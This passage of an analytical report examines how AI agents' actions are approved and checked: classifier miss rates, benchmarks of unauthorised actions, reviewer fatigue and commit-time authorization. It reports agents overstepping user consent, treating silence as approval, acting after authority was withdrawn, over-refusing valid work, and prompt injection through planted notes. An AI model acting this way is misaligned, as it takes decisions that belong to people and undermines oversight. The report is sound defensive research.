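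The 17% is about 9 misses in 52 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and estimating it to within three percentage points would take around 600 cases. The sample is large enough to show that the classifier misses a substantial share of such actions, but too small to show which kinds it misses most or whether a later version with 6 misses is really better.

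The 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overstep that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used them to tune the quick stage and compare designs. A system tends to do better on the cases that guided its design than on new ones, so the real miss rate may be higher.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged how far the user's consent extended. For example, it took "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. It could make the same mistake when the user had earlier approved a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that gained more than it lost.

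Software can prevent part of this by recording what an approval covers. In *SkillGuard* (2026), a permission system for agents' add-on skills, a user can allow an action once, allow it for the session or refuse it. Allowing it for the session stops repeated questions about the same action, but the system copies the original restrictions into the new permission, so the agent gains no other access. If the shop's engineer approved deleting one temporary folder, a record like this would not cover the next folder. The record can't show what she meant by "tidy up the failed orders", because she approved no particular action.

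Later tests mostly concern deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen the classifier. Across all the attacks, including a set Anthropic never saw, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

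In another test, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through planted instructions succeeded against the three Claude models running auto mode. But with auto mode off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the test shows little about what the classifier added. Neither these results nor auto mode's advantage over human reviewers replaces the 17% figure for overeager actions, which are the more relevant kind for a shop whose agent is trying to help.

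### A test of unclear requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests whose purpose was clear but whose limits were not. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts in which a user asks the agent to delete old branches or stored files, cancel jobs, or restart services. The prompts vary in how precisely the user names the target, how many items the wording could cover, and whether the setting is low-risk or high-risk. A fixed policy uses the ticket number, the owner and the setting to determine which items the user has authorised in each prompt.

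The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked in isolated environments with simulated systems. Ji and colleagues examined 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond the user's authority, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, a miss rate of 81.0%.

| | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 actions the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
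| 93 file edits it did not review | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

The file edits account for part of the high rate. When the usual command was missing, the agent often edited a project file that listed the jobs or stored items, and auto mode allows such edits without review. This finding depends on the test's use of project files to represent live systems, where changing a line counted as deleting the item. In many real projects, editing such a list would delete nothing. But some companies do control their servers through project files, and for them an edit can be as serious as a command. The shop could address this by keeping such files outside the agent's project folder or by reserving changes to them.

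Of the actions it reviewed, the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues say their figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised items next to each other. In ordinary work, the wrong item may be easier to recognise. They also tested the version in use in April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model and added rules, including one against commands that affect more than the jobs a user has named.

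The missing facts about ownership probably explain part of the result. The classifier can't determine whether a job belongs to the user without the list of jobs, which Anthropic's design excludes from its input. It seems to have relied on how dangerous an action looked. Between the low-risk and high-risk settings, the share of authorised actions it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while its miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

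It also missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the user had named a single item, compared with 77.6% when the wording was broadest. Ji and colleagues suggest that a command affecting many items attracts attention while a precise one looks routine. If so, an agent that deletes items one by one would be caught less often than one that deletes them together, which is another reason to count the total. The evidence is weak, though, because the mix of tasks differed between the groups. For job cancellation alone, the miss rate showed no steady trend.

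The agent safely completed about 42 of the 128 tasks with auto mode, only slightly more than the 38 it completed with no permission checks. The largest gain was in restarting services, where the number rose from 14 to 19 out of 32. By Ji and colleagues' own count, the classifier correctly blocked only one action in that group, although they credit it with blocking unauthorised restarts. Each prompt was run only once, so the improvement could easily be chance.

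### The same action with and without permission

A reviewer that blocks every refund would stop all the unauthorised ones, so the number of blocked actions is a poor measure of its judgement. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the action fixed and changing only the evidence of permission. A refund might be lawful because an employee holds an active delegation, but forbidden if a manager has withdrawn it. Each of the paper's 50 scenarios has two lawful versions and two forbidden ones. Three security experts labelled the 200 versions independently and agreed on 186.

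Jing and colleagues tested eight automated reviewers, not including auto mode, on 160 of these cases. Two reviewers, the language model Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, got every case right. A reviewer that checks only for harmful content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions, because an unauthorised refund contains nothing offensive or dangerous.

The perfect scores are very different from the AmPermBench results. Jing and colleagues gave each reviewer the policy, the request and the evidence of permission, whereas auto mode's classifier judged without the list of jobs or their owners. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison can't show how much the missing evidence mattered. But it suggests that the shop should give any model that reviews its agent the relevant part of the permission and proof that its condition holds.

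Even when a model has the evidence it needs, a fixed rule is better if the permission is precise enough to write as one. Jing and colleagues also tested three reviewers on 1,215 requests from two systems whose software calculates exactly who may do what. Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time, with one wrong approval and ten wrong refusals. The wrong approval let a user open a folder because he owned a document inside it. The access-control software gets all 1,215 requests right by definition.

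A reviewer can also look safer than it is if its unreadable answers count as refusals. In one run, Jing and colleagues asked a smaller Qwen model to set out its findings along with its decision. It stopped all 80 forbidden actions, but 58 of them only because the software couldn't read its answer. It also allowed only 10 of the 80 lawful actions. When they forced the answers into a readable format, the model still stopped every forbidden action and allowed 71 of the lawful ones. Anyone testing the shop's reviewer should therefore count refusals and unreadable answers separately. Claude Code denies an action when its classifier gives no usable answer, which is the safe choice, but management could learn nothing about the agent from a run of such denials.

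The same reviewer may also give different answers when it sees the same cases again. When the smaller model gave only a decision, it allowed 3, 0 and 14 forbidden actions in three runs of the same cases. In the second run it also blocked 39 of the 80 lawful actions, so counting only the forbidden actions it allowed would have made it look perfect.

Adding an independent reviewer can remove errors, but it can also block many lawful requests. On the 1,215 requests, having Safeguard check everything that Qwen3.5-27B had approved removed its one wrong approval but also rejected 171 lawful requests. In this test, the extra check would be worthwhile only if a wrong approval did more than 171 times as much harm as a needless refusal. Over a third of the test requests were forbidden. If only 1% of the shop's requests were forbidden and the error rates stayed the same, a wrong approval would have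 to do nearly 10,000 times as much harm. Leaking the customer list might be that harmful, but undoing a release probably would not be.

Jing and colleagues recommend choosing a set of lawful requests in advance and requiring every new version of a reviewer to allow all of them. Better results elsewhere can't make up for blocking one of these requests, because a version that does better overall may still block something the shop depends on. The shop's set would include rolling back a release after two unanswered pages, paired with the same rollback when the engineer has answered. Management should rerun both cases whenever it changes the model, the rules or the wording of the permission.

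## The person who answers the request

Escalating an action helps the shop only if the engineer's answer is better than what the agent would have done alone. She needs time to read the request and understand what the action would do, and she has to reply before the delay does more damage than a mistake would. Management can test an automated reviewer by rerunning the same cases, but the engineer's answers may change with the time of day and the number of requests she has already seen.

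### Time to review

Suppose the shop grows, and its agents take 5,000 actions a day and escalate 2% of them. The engineer then gets 100 requests a day, which take her five hours at three minutes each.

| Share escalated | Requests a day | Review time at three minutes each | Time per request if she has two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 2.5 hours | 144 seconds |
| 2% | 100 | 5 hours | 72 seconds |
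| 4% | 200 | 10 hours | 36 seconds |

Halving the escalation rate saves her half a morning, while doubling it means she needs more than a full working day to answer the requests. If she can spare only two hours a day, she can spend three minutes each on at most 40 requests, or 0.8% of the agents' actions.

The daily average also doesn't show queues. She can answer 20 requests an hour, so if an outage brings 40 in one hour, the last will wait about an hour for her. If that request is about a broken checkout losing $10 a minute, the wait costs $600, far more than her time.

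An engineer with a backlog of approval requests may start reading them faster. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster than people can review. Reviewers start to trust the output too much, approve by reflex and eventually lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails. A manager would notice a growing queue, but an engineer who clears 200 requests in two hours looks efficient.

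### Whether people read what they approve

To test how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew was a coding study. They didn't know which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also ran the same commands past auto mode's classifier. The testers stopped 13.6% of them and auto mode stopped 89%. The published counts give the full breakdown:

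| | Auto mode blocks | Auto mode allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refuses | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approves | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same.

The testers had little reason to be careful, because they were working in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose. They all did the same kind of work, and Anthropic was testing a product it sells. The commands were also plainly dangerous, which probably suits a classifier better than ambiguous cases where it must work out what a user meant. Anthropic did not publish how many harmless requests each side refused in this study.

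The lack of stakes could explain much of the 13.6%. It explains the decline less well, because the stakes were just as low at the start of a session. But the testers who reached 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start, so the fall from 17% to 5% may overstate how much any one person tires.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Adding a person like these testers would hardly help, because they refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Auto mode and the testers together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with about 89% for auto mode alone.

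After auto mode has blocked several actions, it goes back to asking the user. In the breakdown, the testers approved 85% of the commands that auto mode would have blocked, so a user who answered the same way would let most of the blocked actions through. Users may read a request more carefully when such requests are rare and include the reason for the block, but the study did not test that.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model grader found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This agrees with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

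If the shop's engineer were as inattentive as the testers, the agent would have less reason to ask her. Suppose she approves every correct rollback and stops only 13.6% of the wrong ones. If a question costs $20 and a wrong rollback costs $400, the agent should ask only when its chance of being right is below 63%, rather than 95%. If she stopped only 5%, asking would never be worth the $20. Management should improve her answers, since letting the agent act more often would leave the wrong rollbacks in place.

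Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which may be rare enough to get their full attention.

### When more review makes things worse

If people miss more as requests accumulate, a rule that escalates more actions can let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with a reviewer who is perfect for the first $C$ requests and then gets worse. At request number $\ell$, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

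$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr).$$

When $C$ is 50, the shop's engineer catches everything in her first 50 requests. Her catch rate falls to 20% by the 90th request and stays there. She averages 76% over 100 requests and 48% over 200.

Suppose the agents attempt 10 dangerous actions a day. Escalating 1% of all actions might send her 6 of them, escalating 2% might send her 8, and escalating 4% might send her 9. If these requests are spread evenly through her day, she stops 6 dangerous actions under the 1% rule, about 6 under the 2% rule and only about 4 under the 4% rule. In this example, going from 50 requests a day to 100 doesn't make the shop any safer, and going from 100 to 200 makes it less safe.

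Turan's own simulation uses 125 actions, most of them hard to judge. With $C$ at 50, the safest rule escalates 72% of them and lets 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the reviewer sees every action. An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. If the reviewer tires after 25 requests, a rule that escalates 88% of routine actions gives the attacker a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions. A rule that escalates 26% keeps that chance at zero until about 100 harmless actions.

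These results depend on the shape of the curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured on people. Turan also assumed that reviewers start out perfect, which looks generous given that testers started at about 17%. If the engineer were equally poor all day, extra requests would waste her time but not lower her rate. The shop could measure its own curve by slipping harmless test requests into her queue and counting how many she refuses at different times of day.

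### What the request shows

Some requests don't tell even an attentive reader enough to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

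The harm may also depend on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals of some invoices. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, and nothing about the file name or the recipient looks wrong.

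In one study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. The two most detailed displays contained the same facts. One listed the agent's steps in order, and the other also combined the relevant steps into a statement of what the action would do, such as sending the auditor a file built from the full invoices.

| What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
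|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted improvement over the full log was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. The statement did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. The statement also has to be accurate, and the monitoring software that would produce it detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test. A reviewer would get no warning about the rest.

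Even with the short description, the volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. They had only 12 requests to judge, half of them were unsafe, and judging was their whole task. The testers met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones while trying to get something else done. The shop's engineer is closer to the testers' position, so management should not expect a better display alone to raise her refusal rate to the volunteers' level.

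A fuller display also takes longer to read. At 39 seconds each, 200 requests would take the engineer a little over two hours, not counting any time spent checking logs. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that requests should show whether an action can be undone. In the shop's case, the engineer would know from that alone which of the 200 requests deserve three minutes.

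### Single steps and whole plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions (its earlier figure was 93%). But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. This suggests that people give more thought to one large decision at the start than to many small ones during a job. A plan states a purpose that the user can compare with what she wanted, while a single command often makes sense only to someone who remembers the steps before it.

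Part of the difference could be arithmetic. If users objected to 3% of steps and rejected any plan that contained such a step, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 independent steps, because

$$1 - 0.97^{16} \approx 39\%.$$

Equally careful users could therefore produce both figures. The figures may also differ because rejecting a plan can simply mean asking for a better one, which takes little effort before work has begun. People who ask for plans may also be more careful to begin with. And if users have already rejected the bad plans, the steps that follow should deserve approval more often.

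Asking the engineer to approve a plan still has a practical advantage, since she reads one request instead of sixteen. In an outage, the agent could propose to stop new orders, copy the damaged table, rebuild it from the backup and reopen the checkout. She could see that the plan would lose the orders placed since the backup, which she might miss if she saw only the command to rebuild the table. However, the plan can't anticipate everything the agent finds. If the backup turns out to be a week old, the agent should ask again, because she approved the repair assuming it would lose a few minutes of orders.

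### Rules that users write for themselves

Users can also reduce the number of requests by giving permission in advance. Of the command-line users in Anthropic's June 2026 figures, 5% let Claude run any shell command. Another 43% let it run programs in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost as much. The share with standing permissions for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off. Many of these users probably chose a broad rule because it was the easiest way to stop the requests, not because they had decided that every command was safe.

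In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether simpler, clearer rules would do better. Each of the 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other 7 went further than the user had asked, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

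One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest, including all 7 unrequested ones, to the participants to decide. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

People who wrote rules blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who judged every action and 54% for those who had the model's help. After adjustment, the gap between the rule writers and those who judged every action was 20.1 percentage points. The gap between the rule writers and those who had the model's help could be due to chance once Yan corrects for multiple comparisons.

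Participants who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves during the day. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that judged everything.

Some of that difference is due to selection, because people who chose "never" no longer saw the actions they would have refused. But even if the first group refused every such action, excluding them would raise its approval rate only to about 46%. People who had written rules may have felt that any action still reaching them had passed a check. The study can't confirm this, because participants did not give their reasons.

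A user's approval arguably makes an action authorised, but participants sometimes approved things they had said they did not want. In 56 cases, participants were asked to approve an action after answering "never" to an example of it before the day began, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Other approvals may have reflected what a user would want. All 31 rule writers who were asked about a call to the airport to confirm the flight said yes, and a real traveller might be glad of the call. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so asking them how in control they felt would not have revealed the difference.

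The rules also did not reliably save time. They reduced the requests from 18 to about 11, but writing them took time. The saving should grow over months. The study lasted about 11 minutes, with no real money or data at stake, and Yan recruited some of the rule writers later than the other participants. The result was similar without those later recruits.

The shop's reserved decisions are all "ask" rules, so how well they protect it depends on how well the engineer answers. Management should forbid outright any action it would never approve, such as sending the customer list to an outside address. Bans can also block necessary actions, and the "never" rules in the study blocked 11 that the day's tasks required. For private data, "never" would have blocked only unrequested actions, but 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask".

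Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated answers and propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to a recipient whom the user always approves. But the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review under time pressure, so a run of approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a preference. A rule learned from the engineer's last 50 approvals could keep allowing actions that she approved without careful review. The shop should base such a rule on decisions that someone has checked.

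### When nobody answers

If the engineer does not reply, what the agent should do with the request depends on how much harm waiting would cause and whether anyone could undo the action.

If nobody answers a request about a reserved decision, the agent should treat the request as refused. If silence counted as approval, the agent could delete the table by asking at 3 a.m., and an agent that leans towards action would have a reason to ask when nobody was there. Refusal leaves the fault unfixed, but the agent can get on with other work. Where delay does little harm, the agent can keep the request open until a set time limit, then treat it as refused or ask someone else.

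A reversible step can reduce the damage in the meantime. The agent might rename the damaged table so that the checkout stops reading it, and the engineer could restore the name in the morning. Management has to permit this step beforehand, because an unanswered request to delete the table doesn't authorise the agent to take a milder step.

Yan proposes a countdown for reversible actions, in which the agent goes ahead unless the user cancels in time. This works while the user is watching the screen, but if she is asleep, a ten-second countdown is no different from acting without asking.

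Passing the request to a deputy gives the best chance of a real answer. If each person replies within ten minutes 80% of the time, independently of the others, one deputy raises the chance of a reply to 96%, and two raise it to 99.2%. People in the same time zone are often asleep at the same time, so their replies are not independent, and a deputy in a distant time zone helps more than a second one nearby. Paging the deputies in turn adds ten minutes each time, which loses another $100 in sales. Paging everyone at once is faster, but each person may leave it to the others to reply.

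A deputy may also judge a request differently from the engineer. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers, the pragmatic one called 87 of 125 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Human engineers may differ less, but the rota should set the order in which the agent pages them, so that the agent can't choose the most lenient one. The deputy also needs the authority to decide. A junior colleague who happens to be awake can't approve a deletion that management has reserved for the engineer.

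Some agents treat silence as approval even after being told not to. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in simulated workplaces, where another model spent up to four turns pressing them to go further. In one scenario, an agent coordinates an urgent software release that needs the release manager's approval. The manager has not responded, and the agent's instructions forbid it to treat a pending approval as given. After a message that the release window was closing, the agent recorded the final approval itself, and after another message it started the release.

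Scenarios of this type test whether the agent makes a decision that belongs to a person. According to one of the four models that judged the runs, the agents did so 15.9% of the time on average, compared with a failure rate of about 54% across all scenario types. The rate for this type ranged from 71.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to zero for GLM-5.1 and two Claude models. In all six of these failures that Jia and colleagues examined closely, the agent had taken urgency, delay or silence as approval.

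The low average is encouraging, but it comes from short simulations, and all 12 models are older than the current flagships. The runs were also not easy to judge, as pairs of human reviewers agreed on whether the agent had behaved safely in 80% of a sample of 160 runs covering every type of failure. The large differences between models matter more to the shop than the average, because it will use one particular model.

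Under the shop's night permission, management chose how the agent should interpret silence. If management has not made that choice, an agent that treats silence as consent to a release or a deletion is giving itself permission. Jia and colleagues recommend that software block a final decision until it receives an approval token, a record that the person entitled to decide has said yes. With this check, the table would not be deleted while the request went unanswered, even if the agent took silence as consent.

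## Authority that expires, and review after the act

An approval token shows that somebody said yes, but the approval may be out of date by the time the agent uses it. Suppose the shop's site runs on ten servers. At 3:00 a.m., after two unanswered pages, the agent starts undoing the faulty release one server at a time. At 3:06, after it has finished five, the engineer acknowledges the page. The agent read its permission correctly at 3:00, but the permission no longer covers the other five servers.

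The permission can also lapse if management withdraws it while the agent is working, or if the permitted action would now have a different effect. If the agent was told to undo the latest release and a colleague publishes another at 3:04, following the instruction would remove the colleague's work and leave the fault in place.

If the condition is two unanswered pages, it is still met after the engineer responds to a third, so the authority continues. Eisenhower's instructions avoided this problem by ending the commander's authority once communication became possible. The shop's grant also needs an end condition, such as "until anyone on the rota acknowledges a page".

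The grant also has to cover a half-finished rollback. If the agent stops after rolling back five of the ten servers, customers may move between two versions of the checkout, which could be worse than either version alone. The agent could instead prepare all ten servers in the background and switch customers over in one step, so that the permission has to hold only at that moment. If that is impossible, the grant should state whether the agent finishes, reverses its work or waits for the engineer.

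### Checking at the moment of effect

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization, which checks authority at the moment an action takes effect. The component that carries out the action, such as the shop's release system, proceeds only if all five elements of the justification hold at that moment.

| Element | What must hold | In the shop |
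|---|---|---|
| Grant | An approval is in force and covers this exact action | Management has not withdrawn the night permission |
| Premises | The facts that the approval relied on are still true | Nobody has acknowledged a page |
| Dependencies | Every step that had to come first is complete | The backup of customers' baskets has finished |
| Binding | The request matches the approved action | The request names the faulty release, not a newer one |
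| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled the route the action takes | The agent's run is still active |

Each confirmation comes from the system responsible for the fact being confirmed. The pager service reports whether anyone has answered, and the release system reports which version is live. The agent can pass on an approval's reference number, but it can't write the confirmations itself.

One justification $J$ has to satisfy every element $k$ that the policy requires. Checking each element separately is weaker:

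$$\exists J\,\forall k:\ J \text{ satisfies } k \qquad\text{is stricter than}\qquad \forall k\,\exists J:\ J \text{ satisfies } k.$$

Suppose the engineer approves a price change based on version 7 of the price list. The list moves to version 8, and she approves the change again but then withdraws that second approval, leaving only the version 7 approval in force. Software that checks separately for an approval in force and an approval for version 8 would find both and allow the change, even though no single approval meets both conditions. Santos-Grueiro found this error only in constructed cases, so nobody knows how common it is in practice.

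Checking that an approval still holds and acting on it also have to be one indivisible operation. In one set of tests, software that reread the approval just before acting caught withdrawals made before the check but missed those made between the check and the action.

Checking an approval and making the change in a single operation is difficult when separate services control the approval and the thing being changed. Santos-Grueiro's solution is for the approval service to issue a reservation that covers one exact action and expires after a short time. The release system uses up the reservation as it makes the change. If the shop's reservations last ten seconds and the engineer answers the pager three seconds into one, the agent can still complete the reserved step during the remaining seven.

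### Approvals that did not cover the action

Commit-time authorization responds to 17 security advisories for three agent products (OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code), all describing faults the vendors have since fixed. In five of them, something changed after the approval. For example, OpenClaw's agent would run a script the user had approved even if someone had since rewritten it. In another, a queued action went ahead after the owner had tightened the policy.

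In the other 12 cases, nothing changed after the approval, but the approval had never covered what the product did. Cursor showed users a command without all its arguments, so they could not see exactly what it would do. OpenClaw accepted an approval for one machine as approval for another. After a user approved a specific version of a plugin, Claude Code could install the latest version from a branch with the same name instead. An expiry time would not have helped, because the approval did not match the action even when the user gave it.

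The 17 advisories can't be used to estimate how often agent products fail this way, because 13 of them concern OpenClaw and Santos-Grueiro chose cases that fit a definition. They do show that the proposed check depends on good drafting. In three cases, it would have worked only if the policy's author had listed the relevant fact, such as the contents of the script.

### Agents whose approval was withdrawn

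Santos-Grueiro also tested how agents behave when their authority changes partway through a task. Five models worked on 18 tasks that made lasting changes to simulated services, with instructions to proceed only while the approval and its conditions still held. During the task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool to look up the current status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without authority.

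| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's safeguards refused many of its requests.

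The results in the column without a signal partly reflect withdrawals that the agents had no way to discover. But the agents could have discovered 14 of the 36 changes with their ordinary tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol still completed 8 of those 14 tasks without authority, Sonnet 9 and Gemma 13. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 runs, but Sonnet did so in only 12. So a shop that gives its agent a way to check whether the engineer has answered can't assume that the agent will use it.

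Notices worked much better for the three stronger models, but a notice has to arrive in time. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the model had sent the change together with its preparatory request, before any notice could reach it. Warnings can also make agents too cautious. In a separate test where agents were told whether their authority was still valid, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in only 4 of 215 invalid cases but also refused to act in all 54 valid ones.

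In a coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet fixed a bug and published the result after the owner had withdrawn approval without telling them. When the publishing system checked only that the code's version was current, all 12 runs published to the live system. The code passed its tests in all 12, so a manager who looked only at the finished work would have seen 12 successes. When the publishing system also checked the approval, none of the 12 runs reached the live system. In 11, the agent published to a separately approved test site instead, as its instructions allowed, and in the other it stopped.

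The result of zero failures follows from the design, since the publishing system enforced the same rule that defined a failure. The agents' behaviour after a refusal is more informative, because they could have looked for a way around the check. However, their instructions included an alternative, which the shop's agent may not have.

### What the extra check costs

Compared with simpler software that performed the same kind of check, Santos-Grueiro's software added an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the approval step and less than 1 millisecond to the full process, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds. These figures therefore don't measure how much time is added by checking at all. Even the full 57 milliseconds would be negligible in a rollback that takes minutes.

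Refusals can block approved work as well as delay it. When sixteen workers tried to change the same item at once, only one succeeded, because its change created a new version and invalidated the other fifteen approvals. A single agent can also invalidate its own approvals. In one test, all five models sent two approved changes together, and the first change invalidated the approval for the second. If the shop's approval named the version of the whole site, the agent would lose its authority for the other nine servers after undoing the release on the first. The approval should name each server separately or cover the full sequence.

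### Expiry, re-checking and earned authority

The simplest alternative is to let the permission expire after a fixed time. Neither the pager nor the release system has to report anything, but the permission can outlast its condition. If the engineer becomes reachable at a random moment during a 60-minute permission, the agent keeps its authority for another 30 minutes on average. A 10-minute permission reduces that to 5 minutes, but then a 12-minute rollback can't finish before the permission expires.

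Continuous re-checking adjusts an agent's authority whenever relevant evidence changes. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a trading agent whose tests covered normal markets. If the market is severely disrupted, the test results are still valid but don't cover the new conditions, so the system might lower the agent's trading limit, require human approval or let it only recommend trades. An update to the agent's model could have the same effect. New evidence can restore the agent's authority, but never beyond a ceiling that the senior authority has set.

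The system numbers each state of the agent's authority. An order approved under state 41 may still be queued when new evidence lowers the trading limit and creates state 42. The software that submits orders then rejects the old approval, even though nobody has edited the policy. The paper's only test of this used a simulated broker.

An agent can earn more authority through its record, up to a similar ceiling. Zhang and Zhang propose a version of this for agents that change over time, in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026). As Santos-Grueiro describes it, a single live permission must cover all of an action's effects, and the agent can't combine several smaller permissions. The shop might let a new agent only recommend rollbacks, then let it undo releases on one server, and later on all ten. The agent still wouldn't be allowed to delete data, however good its record became.

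A good record takes time to build. If reviewers found that 50 rollbacks in a row were justified, the shop could be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of such rollbacks were unjustified. But 50 rollbacks without a complaint would be much weaker evidence, since nobody may have checked whether customers were affected. The record is also evidence about the model that made those rollbacks, so a new model should not automatically get the old one's authority.

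| | Engineer answers midway | Agent targets the wrong release | Agent was wrong that customers were affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | Ends the permission only when time runs out | Does not detect it | Does not detect it |
| Commit-time check | Detects it if the pager reports to it | Detects it | Detects it only if another system can report the fact |
| Continuous re-checking | Detects it if the pager reports to it | Detects it only if it checks each action | Detects it only if new evidence arrives |
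| Earned authority | Does not detect it | Counts it later, if someone reviews the action | Counts it later, if someone reviews the action |

The last column is the hardest to check because deciding whether customers were affected takes judgement. Re-checking a judgement can repeat the original mistake. If automated tests caused the payment errors, a model that reads the same log before rolling back each server will probably make the same mistake ten times. If its mistakes are independent instead and it makes them 5% of the time, ten checks would wrongly interrupt a valid rollback 40% of the time, which is also the chance of misjudging at least one of ten permissions. According to the paper on continuous authorization, writing a requirement into a policy doesn't guarantee protection if nobody can reliably observe whether it is met.

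### Emergency access to patient records

When software can't check a condition in time, the senior authority can let the delegate act first and have someone review the action later. Hospitals do this with patient records. A doctor may need the record of an unconscious patient whom the software doesn't list as hers, so many systems let her override the restriction. The system logs the override, often called "breaking the glass", for review. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis by Lillian Rostad, explains that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules and that access to information takes priority over privacy in a crisis.

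In practice, staff can use the exception so often that it becomes routine. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined a Norwegian hospital's access logs and found that exceptions were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. The logs were too large to audit for misuse, and many of the recorded reasons were uninformative or came from a preset list. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* reports that, in a Norwegian study, staff authorised themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records, and about 45% of users did so.

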